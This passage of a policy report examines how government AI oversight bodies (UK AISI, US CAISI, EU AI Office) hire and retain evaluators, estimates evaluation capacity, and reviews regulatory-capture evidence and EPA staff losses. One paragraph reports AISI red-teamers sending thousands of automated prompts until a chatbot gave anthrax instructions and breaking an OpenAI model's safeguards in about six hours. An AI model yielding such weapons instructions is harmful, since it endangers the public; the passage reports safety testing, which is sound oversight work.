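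CAISI's headcount is less certain. Transformer reported in July 2026 that AISI had more than three times as many staff. CAISI therefore had fewer than about 83 people if the comparison used AISI's total staff, or around 30 if it used only technical staff. The budget suggests a number towards the lower end. The Institute for Progress estimates that a technical employee costs the government about $350,000 a year with overheads, so $15 million would pay for about 43 of them and nothing else. This calculation excludes any people on loan from other agencies.

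Published counts of the AI Office's safety staff include 35, 36, 38 and "over 40", which look like counts of one team at slightly different dates. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who said the Office had 145 staff in six teams, with 38 people in AI safety, 34 in regulation and compliance, and the rest in teams handling matters such as robotics and health. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counted 36 in what it called the evaluation unit, which must be the safety unit. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had told the European Parliament in June that this unit had more than 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

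The figure of 35 comes from Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, who told Soares that only about 35 people "work on enforcement." That would match the size of either of the two units, but not both combined, since together they employ 71 people according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

The EU's AI Office has grown slowly. In May 2024 the Commission planned for it to have more than 140 staff (Law Society of Ireland, *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140*). That December the Office had around 85, about 30 of whom worked on the AI Act, according to the German MEP Voss in *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024). It did not pass 140 until 2026.

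On July 31, 2026, two days before the Office's enforcement powers began, the Associated Press reported that Brussels was expanding it by 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies, but the posts were still only a proposal. Soares noted that they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) almost certainly advertises the same posts. It lists about 40 contracts to be offered over the course of 2027, which the Commission may postpone or cancel. Only one of the four job profiles is for technology specialists. The others are for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, so the safety unit will gain far fewer than 38 evaluators.

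### Obstacles to hiring

Most offers at the AI Security Institute fall between £65,000 and £145,000 (about $195,000), according to its August 2026 job advertisement *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. The top of the ordinary US federal pay scale is almost the same, at $195,200 in Washington in 2025. The EU AI Office advertised salaries from $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025, though EU staff pay little tax on them. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that these would be good salaries in almost any other sector.

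Technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year. Paying a hundred evaluators that much would take more than AISI's annual budget, so none of these bodies can match the companies. They recruit people willing to take a large pay cut, and The New York Times found many at AISI who had turned down multimillion-dollar packages. Salary still matters, because someone willing to earn a fifth of the market rate may not be able to live on a tenth.

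The EU AI Office also loses candidates because it hires slowly. An applicant for one of the 2027 contracts has to register in the EU's central recruitment database and fill in a separate form for the Office. When a post comes up, officials search the forms for the best matches. Those candidates may then have to take a computer-based multiple-choice test and attend an interview, and passing doesn't guarantee them a job. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Transformer that the process took several months and that some candidates had accepted other jobs while they waited. Senior posts took longer. Applications for the Office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty the following autumn. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, held it by August 2026.

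AISI's August advertisement describes a long hiring process, with six stages from application to a final conversation with senior leaders. But one stage is a take-home exercise, which the candidate then discusses with someone who already does the job. An engineer who can evaluate models has a better chance of showing that skill there than in a multiple-choice test.

The speed of the hiring procedure hardly matters at CAISI at present. NIST announced in December 2025 that CAISI would bring in experts through federal hiring, guest researcher arrangements and work with non-profits, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. But by the end of September 2026, NIST's *Careers at CAISI* listed all six of its teams as "not hiring at this time." NIST gave no reason. Either a flat budget or the lack of a permanent director would be enough to explain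 it.

Nationality rules limit the pool of candidates regardless of pay. CAISI employs only American citizens, and the AI Office employs only EU citizens, who must also work in a second EU language. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, also described an unwritten pressure to keep some balance among the 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, said very few Europeans had the right skills to begin with. AISI says it may be able to hire people of any nationality. Xander Davies, who leads the AISI team that attacks models' safeguards, is a 25-year-old American who joined after Harvard and could not have applied to the AI Office without EU citizenship.

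Security clearance limits that freedom somewhat. The AISI post advertised in August requires a clearance for which candidates should normally have lived in Britain for five years. AISI will sponsor the application, and some of its other posts need only a lighter check, but a researcher who has spent the last decade in California may not qualify for the most sensitive work. Clearance also partly justifies the American citizenship rule, because CAISI tests models in classified settings and American clearances normally go only to citizens.

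The last obstacle is location. Pal said that sought-after European specialists move to the United States or settle in cities such as London, Paris and Amsterdam, but the Office's contracts are all in Brussels. AISI has a central London office, allows some home working and can place people in six other British cities. CAISI requires staff to work in person, but it has offices in downtown San Francisco and Washington, so engineers at San Francisco AI companies can join it without moving.

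### Remedies and their costs

AISI pays more than the civil service scale allows by splitting salaries into a base and a technical allowance. At the highest advertised level, the base is £74,605, in line with civil service pay, and the allowance is £70,395. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base, which saves AISI about £20,000 a year on each recruit at that level.

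The allowance is good value. If AISI paid a hundred technical staff the £145,000 maximum, their pay would total £14.5 million, or 22% of its yearly budget. The bigger drawback is morale, since a colleague on the same base salary without an allowance earns about half as much. A later government could probably also cut an allowance more easily than a salary.

American agencies can hire some people without the normal competition and pay them above the normal ceiling. The Institute for Progress recommends that CAISI use these exceptions for senior researchers and team leaders. The exceptions carry a risk, because the rules that slow down hiring also stop politicians from giving jobs to their friends. A sensible compromise would be to relax the rules on pay and speed but still hire on merit. AISI does roughly this. Its technical posts are outside the standard pay framework for government technologists,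 but its direct employees are still civil servants, and candidates have to prove they can do the work.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI should be able to recruit talented people for "tours of duty." Short terms attract people who don't want a government career, but each newcomer has to learn the job. If evaluators need six months to become fully useful and stay for two years, only about 30 people on a team of 40 are fully useful at any time. The AI Office has a similar problem, though not by choice, because its new contracts initially last one year and can't be extended beyond six years.

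Secondments, in which another employer lends a member of staff, are quicker than permanent hiring. In the United States, universities and state governments can lend people to federal agencies, and one federal agency can lend staff to another while still paying them. The borrowing agency then gets an expert for free, but the lender may want that expert back just when a new model has alarmed both agencies and both need the help. The Institute for Progress regards such loans as stopgaps that would not be enough even for a minimal CAISI.

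Several bodies can also share a technical team. Few agencies need a full-time specialist in nerve agents, and the Institute for Progress expects CAISI to build its chemical, biological and nuclear tests with departments that already employ such people. It also suggests that other agencies buy evaluations from CAISI. The EU's cybersecurity agency supports the AI Office. Sharing works well for expertise that a body needs a few times a year, but badly for a core skill, because one agency has to wait when two need the same team in the same week.

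### Why AISI hired faster than the AI Office

AISI reached about 250 people within two years of its launch in November 2023. The AI Office, founded two months later, had just over 125 at about the same point.

The gap is partly because the Office has to enforce a law and needs lawyers and case handlers, whereas AISI can concentrate on research. But Uuk found the gap puzzling because a body with binding deadlines has more reason to hire quickly. The need for lawyers also doesn't explain why the Office struggled to find engineers.

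Money explains more of the difference between AISI and the Office, since AISI's initial £100 million was more than double the Office's early funding. AISI's founders also deliberately freed it from much of the normal bureaucracy, its chair, Hogarth, told Transformer. The Office is a department of the Commission, so it inherited the Commission's pay scales, tests and citizenship rule, and it can change few of them itself.

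Competitive pay and a good location can't be sufficient, because CAISI has both and has remained tiny. Its ordinary pay ceiling is practically the same as AISI's, and it has an office in the city where many of the candidates live. CAISI lacks AISI's budget and its freedom to hire foreigners, but three bodies are too few to show which of those matters more. For the AI Office, the citizenship rule looks like the hardest obstacle to remove, while faster procedures and a technical allowance would be easier reforms. At least two AI Office staff moved to AISI in 2025, so some Europeans evidently preferred AISI's terms.

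### A worked example of capacity

The following calculation illustrates how many models a team of this size can examine. Its assumptions are invented and do not describe the AI Office.

A team of 36 people who each work 44 weeks a year has 1,584 person-weeks. If two thirds of that time goes to evaluating models and the rest to meetings, training, correspondence and building new tests, the team has 1,056 person-weeks for evaluations. An evaluation that takes eight people six weeks uses 48 person-weeks, so the team could complete 22 a year.

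| Change to the example | Evaluations a year |
|---|---|
| No change | 22 |
| Only 24 of the 36 are able to evaluate models | About 15 |
| Half of staff time goes to evaluation | 16 or 17 |
| Each evaluation takes twelve people eight weeks | 11 |
| The three changes above together | 5 or 6 |
| Each evaluation takes four people three weeks | 88 |
| 19 evaluators join, half of the 38 new posts | About 34 |

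The number of evaluations a body can complete depends far more on how thorough each one is than on the number of staff. A director under pressure can always report more evaluations by making each one shallower, so a count of completed evaluations is of little use for judging a body unless it also publishes what they involved.

Between April and July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced or released five models that governments had reason to examine: Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. At that rate, the two companies would produce 15 a year. If six other developers, including Google and the leading Chinese companies, each produced two a year, the total would be 27. The team in the example could evaluate somewhat fewer than that, and would have no time to re-examine models already in use.

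The yearly total also doesn't account for timing. Two thirds of 36 people is 24, enough for three teams of eight. If four important models arrive in the same month, one has to wait about six weeks, by which time its developer may have released it. Six weeks is also longer than the maximum of 30 days' early access under President Trump's voluntary scheme. Evaluators can work faster when they must, as AISI did when it released its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. But a body needs spare staff to do that without dropping other work, and budget offices tend to see spare staff as waste.

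### The call for 160 staff

Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended that the AI Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, because it found that the Office's projected staff and budget look inadequate for the enforcement work ahead. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports the recommendation and the finding, but not how the figure was calculated. The whole Office would also have had 160 staff if it had hired the 35 people it planned to add by the end of 2025, but that total is a separate figure. Voss wanted more than 200 people implementing the AI Act.

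The Institute for Progress did publish the method behind its estimate for CAISI. Its analysts listed the tasks the administration had given CAISI and grouped them into four areas of work. They asked people at leading evaluation organisations what each area would require, and compared the answers with staffing at bodies such as AISI. Assuming a cost of $350,000 per staff member, they estimated $52 million for the four areas. Support staff, overheads, outside contracts and computing brought the total to as much as $84 million. If the whole $52 million were spent on staff, it would pay for about 150 people, close to Pour Demain's figure for Brussels.

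That agreement is weaker support than it seems, because an estimate checked against AISI will tend to come out near AISI's size, and nobody has shown that AISI's size is the right one. The institute also assumed that a set of tests could run for many years without major updates, which would free the engineers who built it. In its August advertisement, AISI says its cyber team continuously builds more realistic practice networks because the models keep improving. If tests need major updates much sooner than the institute assumed, $84 million is too low.

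On the assumptions of the example above, 160 people could carry out about 98 evaluations a year, several times the likely number of important releases. The case for 160 therefore also has to rest on the regulator's other work, such as checking developers' documents, investigating breaches, negotiating binding commitments and defending fines in court. The Office is also acquiring responsibility for AI products whose makers built the underlying model themselves. If 60 of the 160 were evaluators, they could carry out about 37 evaluations a year, leaving 100 people for everything else. A total of 160 seems reasonable, though 120 or 200 might be equally defensible. A legislature that receives a request for a round number of staff should ask for a list of the tasks they would do.

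### Whether a small team can rely on outsiders and AI tools

One could argue that an oversight body doesn't need 160 people if it has 30 very good ones who hire outsiders for the routine work. If two staff can supervise an outside evaluation for six weeks, each evaluation uses 12 person-weeks of the body's staff time instead of 48, and the team in the example could oversee 88 a year.

Outside evaluators are hard to find. Christoph describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as even thinner than the AI Office's own unit. The Office can appoint experts from its 60-member scientific panel, but they are advisers rather than a standing workforce, and some other evaluators depend on the developers for their income. The Institute for Progress favours doing much of the research outside government, yet it set aside only 10% on top of CAISI's staff costs and overheads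 for contracts and grants. The two supervisors also have to be good enough to notice when a contractor has run the wrong test, so the body needs its most expensive people whether or not it contracts out the testing.

AI tools are a more promising answer. Davies' team at AISI used a custom algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax. The team got past the safeguards on a new OpenAI model in about six hours. Evaluators spend much of their remaining time reading. The Institute for Progress describes staff reading through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force, or failed because the question was flawed. A good model could do much of the first reading. Suppose 32 of the 48 person-weeks in the example go on running tests and reading records, and AI tools cut that to eight. An evaluation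 would then take 24 person-weeks, and the same team could do 44 a year.

Some of that gain will disappear, because better AI also makes evaluations longer. AISI says frontier models can now work independently for days, and each run leaves a far longer record than a chatbot's answer. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how AI agents are evaluated, told the Associated Press that a correct final result can hide a serious mistake along the way, so somebody has to examine all the steps. If a model does this, an evaluator must check that it catches what a person would, especially if the model comes from the developer being tested. The tools also cost money to run, unless the developer supplies them free, which makes the evaluator dependent on the developer.

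CAISI's experience counts against the small-team argument, though not decisively. Transformer described CAISI's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington, but AISI had more than three times as many people looking for vulnerabilities. OpenAI, in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic, in its documentation for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, both listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none from CAISI. However, the companies chose what to list, and CAISI may have reported findings in secret.

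## Managing ties between staff and AI companies

An oversight body will often hire good evaluators from the companies it tests, and may later lose them to the same companies. These moves bring knowledge into government, but they can give a company influence over the people who are supposed to check it. Whoever designs the body needs to understand how this influence works to limit it without losing the knowledge.

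### How companies come to influence their regulators

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because the gains from bending a rule go to a few firms while the losses are spread across the public. Suppose that dropping a testing requirement would save five AI developers $100 million each, and that the resulting accidents would cost 300 million people a total of $1 billion. The public would lose twice what the developers gained, but each person would lose only about $3, too little to justify writing to a legislator. Each developer could spend $10 million on lobbying and still gain $90 million if the requirement were dropped.

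Dickinson (2026) applies this argument to AI in *Law Proofing the Future* and expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them. He concludes that governments should mostly leave AI to general law, such as the law on fraud and negligence. A body that only tests models can do less for a company than a regulator can, but a mild report on a new model may still be worth a lot to its developer.

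Firms also know things their regulators don't. In a 1991 model by the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, a legislature relies on an agency to find out how efficient a firm is. If the agency learns that the firm's costs are low and keeps quiet, the legislature pays the firm too much, and the firm can share some of the excess with the agency's staff. The legislature can respond by rewarding staff who report the truth, or by reducing what the firm gains from their silence.

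Rewarding evaluators for reporting flaws would be hard in AI. If a flaw would delay a release by a month and cost the developer $50 million, no government could pay the evaluator who found it anything close to what silence is worth to the developer. It is easier to have a second evaluator read the same test records, so that one evaluator's silence would not hide the flaw.

Companies can also benefit from knowing more without corrupting anyone, for example by burying honest staff in complex submissions.

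A regulator's staff may also go easy on a company because they hope to work there. This can happen even if they never discuss a job with anyone, since they can guess what a future employer would like.

Staff can come to favour an industry even when they don't expect to gain from it. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) argues that regulators are more easily persuaded by people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status and people they know socially. In one experiment Kwak describes, researchers gave some participants "star" status, supposedly for their results in a trivia quiz but in fact almost at random. Other participants then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Kwak also describes a 2010 visit to a large financial institution by staff from a new consumer protection agency. A company executive mistook an official from one of the older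 bank regulators for a member of the new agency's staff, and the official replied, "No, I'm one of you."

It also matters whom a regulator's staff never meet. According to ProMarket, lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, constantly deal with defence lawyers but seldom deal directly with the lawyers who sue companies on behalf of investors. An AI evaluator may likewise talk to developers' engineers every week and never meet anyone harmed by a model.

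This influence need not favour a developer's commercial interests. Evaluators probably deal mostly with developers' safety staff, some of whom are more worried about the dangers of AI than their employers are. Jacob Coxon, for example, resigned from Anthropic over these dangers in September 2026. An evaluator with many such friends might become too alarmed rather than too relaxed. Either effect is hard to demonstrate, as Kwak concedes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), because officials always have other reasons for their decisions.

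### What counts as proof of capture

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) set a demanding standard for showing that an industry has captured a regulator. The accuser must give an account of the public interest that evidence could prove wrong, and show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's. The accuser must also show that the industry deliberately sought this shift and that its actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. People often call a regulator captured simply because an industry benefited from its decisions, which falls well short of this standard.

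In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railroads' regulator, because the commission would increasingly see things the railroads' way. The letter shows only what Olney expected to happen, though scholars have often quoted it as evidence of regulatory capture.

A recent claim about AI has the same weakness. In July 2026 the Trump administration was debating whether to restrict Chinese AI models. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, argued that restrictions would mainly benefit OpenAI and Anthropic, which he called a "duopoly" trying to eliminate open-source competition, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*.

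| What Carpenter and Moss require | How Sacks's claim stood in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| A testable account of the public interest | Sacks could have supplied one, for example that cheap open models help Americans more than they endanger national security, but officials disagreed about that |
| A shift in policy toward the industry | Officials who feared for innovation had blocked the earlier proposals, and the new ones were still under debate |
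| Deliberate action by the companies that helped cause the shift | The companies stood to gain, which gave them a motive but did not show that they had influenced anyone |

The claim was therefore far from proven. The administration had also blacklisted Anthropic in February and restricted its models in June, which a government under Anthropic's control would be unlikely to do. Sacks would have a much stronger case if the government adopted restrictions broader than security required and records showed that the two companies had lobbied for them. For the first condition, Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one could measure the public interest by the purposes Congress wrote into the relevant law.

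Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Strong capture leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation or an entirely new regulator, while regulation under weak capture still helps, but less than it should. They suspect that weak capture is common. Their distinction partly answers Dickinson, because evidence that developers had influenced an AI regulator would be a reason to abolish it only if the influence had eliminated its benefits.

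Their standard is meant for accusations, and they accept that it will miss some real cases. A government can adopt conflict-of-interest rules with less evidence, just as a bank can require two signatures on a large payment without first proving theft. But strict rules put off recruits, so governments still need to know how much harm staff ties usually do.

### Evidence from patents and securities

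Many examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office leave for better-paid jobs at the law firms that file patent applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked about a million applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired those examiners. The office assigns applications within each specialist unit roughly at random, so examiners could not choose easy applications from firms they liked. Tabakovic and Wollmann also compared each examiner's decisions on a future employer with the same examiner's decisions on other firms, so examiners who were lenient to everyone would not distort the result.

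Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. They were also more generous to other firms in their future employer's ZIP code, as one would expect if they were trying to please several possible employers. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. The patents they granted to future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a sign that the examiners had let through weaker applications. Unspoken understandings would produce the same pattern without a bargain.

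Among SEC lawyers, the evidence mostly points the other way. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) followed 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. Those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC had been tougher while at the agency. Compared with lawyers who joined a firm at the median for such work, those who joined one at the 75th percentile had worked on cases with 28% higher damages and were 7.4% more likely to have charged the company's chief executive personally.

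The SEC results have some exceptions. Lawyers who left for these specialist firms were softer on some measures if they worked in Washington, or if the firm already employed many former SEC staff. The data leave out investigations that the SEC dropped before bringing a case, where a favour would be easiest to hide. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) calls the research on the SEC's revolving door inconclusive.

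The patent and SEC findings are compatible if officials try to show the qualities their future employers value. A firm that files patents gains directly from a lenient examiner, and it sees the examiner's name on every decision. A firm that defends companies against the SEC wants lawyers who know how to win difficult cases. Companies also seem to want former regulators more when regulation gets stricter. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* found that firms appointed 10.3% to 28.9% more former regulators after the rules for those firms became considerably stricter. This gives officials a reason to write demanding rules, and perhaps needlessly complicated ones.

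AI evaluators have reasons to be both tough and lenient. An evaluator who gets past a model's safeguards in six hours has shown a skill that developers pay for, so the hope of a job should encourage hard testing. But an evaluator who argues that a flaw is serious enough to delay a release costs the developer money. The pressure to be lenient is therefore probably strongest when a body decides how serious a flaw is. A director could give that decision to people who are unlikely to work for a developer. Evaluators whose work nobody else checks are also more like the patent examiners, whose supervisors approved most of their decisions with little scrutiny, than the SEC lawyers, whose cases ended in public results.

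### Hiring evaluators from AI companies

Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, so most people who have helped to build one have worked for a leading developer. A body that refuses to hire them loses the people most likely to notice that a developer has run an easy version of a test, but if it relies on them, many of its evaluators will have friends at the companies they test, and perhaps shares in them. Some excellent evaluators, such as AISI's Xander Davies, come from elsewhere, but probably not enough to staff a body.

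People also move from government to the companies. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, was previously a special adviser to British prime minister Boris Johnson (Willison, 2026). In June 2026, Graham was reportedly about to meet the US Commerce Department, which had just restricted Anthropic's models.

A little evidence about hiring from industry is reassuring. In a smaller sample, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who came from private law firms and other SEC lawyers. But a lawyer who has defended dozens of companies probably feels less loyalty to any one of them than an engineer feels to an AI developer after five years there.

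The most prominent attempt to bring a developer's researcher into an oversight body came in April 2026, when the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to lead CAISI. Burns started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to anonymous sources in a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026).

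The Commerce Department's account was milder. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Mitchell's sources said Burns was still in the joining process when the department selected Chris Fall instead. A spokesman praised Fall's scientific leadership and did not mention Anthropic. In August, Representative Ro Khanna wrote to the department about the reported removals of both Burns and Fall and asked for answers by September 1. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) published the letter.

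The accounts differ on whether Burns had taken up the post, but neither describes an ordinary conflict of interest, such as shares he had refused to sell. The Post's sources said officials were concerned about his past work for Anthropic, which had been fighting with the administration. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a supply chain risk. If that was the reason, officials were worried about Burns's loyalty to the administration at least as much as about his independence from industry.

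There was still a legitimate question about whether Burns could judge Anthropic fairly. The department could have settled it before offering him the job by requiring him to sell any Anthropic shares and leave decisions about the company to a deputy for a year. If the White House thought the director needed to be able to handle decisions about Anthropic, it could have said so then. Instead, researchers considering a similar move have learned that they can lose the job within days because of a past employer, even after the department has chosen them. Since nobody published a rule, they can't tell which employers will be a problem next year.

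### What each safeguard costs in recruits

Disclosure rules deter fewer recruits than other ways of managing these ties. They require staff to report their past employers, their shares and any talks about future jobs, and to tell the regulator where they go when they leave. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already requires some of this. Over five years, its former staff filed 789 notices that they intended to represent clients before the agency, sometimes within days of leaving, according to Chicago Booth.

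Disclosure lets outsiders look for the effects of a conflict of interest, but it does not remove the conflict. Tabakovic and Wollmann could study patent examiners only because records showed who had decided each application and where former examiners worked. An AI regulator could record who worked on each evaluation, how serious they judged each flaw to be and which company they later joined. With only a few dozen evaluators, though, a pattern might take many years to emerge.

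Selling shares is a much bigger sacrifice. AI companies pay their staff partly in equity that vests over time, and people who leave early lose the unvested part. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his equity vested, and told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." Someone who keeps shares in a developer may lose money by reporting a danger. One reader, commenting on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a researcher's post about joining the company, argued that people who evaluate a model should not stand to lose huge sums if they find it unsafe. This argument applies even more strongly to public officials.

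Requiring recruits to sell their shares in AI developers will put off some candidates, but it is worth losing them, because few people would trust a favourable report from an evaluator who profits from it. If an engineer sells $1 million of shares to join an oversight body and the price doubles within a year, the engineer has lost out on $1 million, about five times the top salary in AISI's advertisement. American officials who have to sell can at least postpone the tax on their gains if they reinvest in government bonds or broad funds. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly, so a recruit may have to do other work until the company allows a sale.

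Unvested equity needs a separate rule. A developer could offer to let an employee's shares keep vesting during two years in government, which would make recruiting much easier. The body should refuse such offers, because the developer would in effect still be paying a person who evaluates it.

Recusal means staff stay out of decisions in which they have a conflict of interest. It works fairly well for past employment but badly for shares, because a shareholder in one developer can also gain from a harsh report on its rival. An evaluator who owned shares in OpenAI would also have to stay out of evaluations of Anthropic and Google, and so could do very little of the job.

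If staff must recuse themselves from work on a former employer, the body can still hire them, but it has fewer people for some evaluations. For example, if eight of its 24 evaluators recently left the same developer and all are recused, 16 remain to evaluate that developer, enough for two teams of eight instead of three. The body also loses the people who know that developer's systems best. A sensible compromise would be to let them explain those systems and suggest tests, but leave the conclusions to others. This arrangement is harder for a director, who can't avoid decisions about the most important developers for long, so a body should be more cautious about recent employment when choosing its head than when hiring an engineer.

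Waiting periods limit what people can do after they leave. Senior SEC officials may not appear before the agency on behalf of clients for a year after leaving, but they can still advise new colleagues behind the scenes, according to POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*. A ban on joining a developer at all would be more effective, but much more likely to deter recruits. Both deHaan and colleagues and Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that restricting later jobs can make it harder for an agency to attract talented people. A year is also a long time to be away from frontier models, and someone who could earn $1 million a year at a developer would lose that much by waiting.

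A narrower rule would bar evaluators only from joining a developer whose model they had tested in the past six months. But there are so few leading developers that a busy evaluator might test models from all of them in that time, so the body would have to assign each evaluator to particular developers to leave jobs at the others open. It could also pay people while they waited. If 20 evaluators on £145,000 left AISI in a year and each waited six months on full pay, it would cost £1.45 million, or about 2% of AISI's annual budget. That seems a reasonable cost for making the rule easier to bear, although evaluators would still miss out on the higher salary they could have earned while waiting.

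Hiring from several companies reduces the influence of any one of them. A team with former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google is less likely to accept one company's habits as normal, and a director can keep a company's former employees from forming a majority on evaluations of that company. But a former OpenAI researcher may be too harsh on Anthropic, and people from all three may share assumptions that seem odd to everyone else. Kwak's argument is therefore a reason to add people from outside the industry, such as virologists and hospital network defenders, who have spent their careers dealing with the kinds of harm the models might cause. They will need time to learn how the models work, and the body will need enough people from AI companies to teach them.

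## What is lost when experienced staff leave

Even an oversight body that manages its ties to industry well will lose experienced evaluators. Some will take better-paid jobs, and a government can push others out. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pollution and chemicals, lost almost a quarter of its staff in the first year of the second Trump administration. The EPA is far larger and older than any AI oversight body, but its scientists also judge whether companies' products are as safe as the companies claim.

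### The closure of the EPA's research office

The closure followed a long dispute about toxicity estimates. In 1985 the EPA set up the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), a programme that works out whether a chemical harms people and at what dose. From 1996 IRIS belonged to the Office of Research and Development, the agency's scientific arm, which wrote no rules. The EPA offices that regulate air, water, land and chemicals used IRIS's estimates in their rules, so a strict estimate could cost manufacturers a lot of money.

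On January 27, 2025, a week after President Trump took office, the American Chemistry Council (2025) and dozens of other trade groups wrote to Lee Zeldin, his nominee to run the EPA. They asked him to disband IRIS, return its work to the programme offices and stop using its assessments in regulations. They did not ask for mass layoffs in the research office, according to Inside Climate News' *Dismantling of EPA’s Scientific Research Arm Fulfills Key Chemical Industry Goal* (2025).

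The administration went further than the trade groups had asked. Agency documents that became public in March showed that as many as 1,155 of the office's 1,540 staff could lose their jobs (Daly, 2025, *EPA eliminates research and development office as it begins thousands of layoffs*). Zeldin announced the closure on July 18, while the agency was offering staff a third round of buyouts. Those who accepted stopped working but stayed on the payroll until their departure took effect. The EPA began reassigning the office's scientists on September 22, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Eliminated Office of Research and Development* (2026).

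Congress had tried to prevent this. In the summer of 2025 a Senate committee said it was "appalled" and ordered the EPA to halt the closure, according to E&E News' *Senate spending bills take Trump to task*. The spending law that Trump signed on January 23, 2026 was weaker. It directed the EPA to "maintain staffing levels" so that it could carry out its mission and legal duties, according to the Environmental Protection Network's *EPA Staffing Fact Sheet* (2026), but did not specify a number.

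That instruction was open to different interpretations. Republicans on the House Appropriations Committee said the law rejected provisions that would have halted the staffing changes. Chellie Pingree, a Democrat who helped negotiate it, called the law a rebuke to the administration. The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, calculated that the EPA needed 15,500 people to carry out the law, while the agency thought it already had enough. The EPA promised to follow the law. Three weeks after Trump signed it, the agency told Congress that the research office had closed.

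A 1981 law did not save the office either. It required the EPA to run a separately identified programme of long-term research and to spend 15% of its research money on that work, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing Environmental Protection Through Science and Technology* (2026). The law protected a type of research, at least on paper, but not the people doing it.

The staff cuts might well have happened without the trade groups' letter, since Trump had promised in 2016 to shrink the EPA to "little tidbits". The case for industry influence is stronger for IRIS itself. In April 2026 the deputy administrator gave the programme offices responsibility for all parts of a risk assessment, much as the trade groups had asked, and told them to review past decisions that had relied on IRIS (Fotouhi, 2026, *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments*).

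### Who left

At the end of January 2026 the EPA had 12,849 employees, 24% fewer than a year earlier, according to Inside Climate News' *EPA Hits 40-Year Lows in Staffing After Trump Targets Its Public Health* (2026). The agency lost staff at more than twice the rate of the federal workforce. It lost an even larger share of its health specialists and people with doctorates, and it lost most of its team leaders.

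Almost 2,000 people left at the end of December alone. Their median length of service was 30.3 years, compared with 10.8 years for the staff who remained. If those medians are close to the averages, the people who left in December were about 13% of the staff but had about 30% of the agency's combined years of service.

The EPA's scientists are also publishing less. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, a non-profit, counted 61 peer-reviewed papers by EPA scientists between January and May 5, 2026, compared with 339 in all of 2024. At that pace they would publish 183 in 2026, or 54% of the 2024 figure, according to Eos (2026). Papers can take years to appear, so many of the 61 probably describe work done before the closure, and the count could fall further. But managers told some researchers to pause publication, which lowers the count even if the research went ahead.

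Part of the old office survives as the Office of Applied Science and Environmental Solutions, which reports to the EPA's administrator. The office's top scientist, Maureen Gwinn, confirmed to a House subcommittee in June 2026 that she had written a memo requiring political leaders to support its scientific work, according to Nextgov's *EPA's research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says* (2026). She acknowledged some delays while officials checked research against executive orders, and said it was too early to tell whether science at the agency had got better or worse. By then the administration had proposed cutting the research budget by $235 million, to $281 million, in fiscal 2027, according to Hill Heat's *Budget Hearing* (2026).

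### The case for the reorganisation

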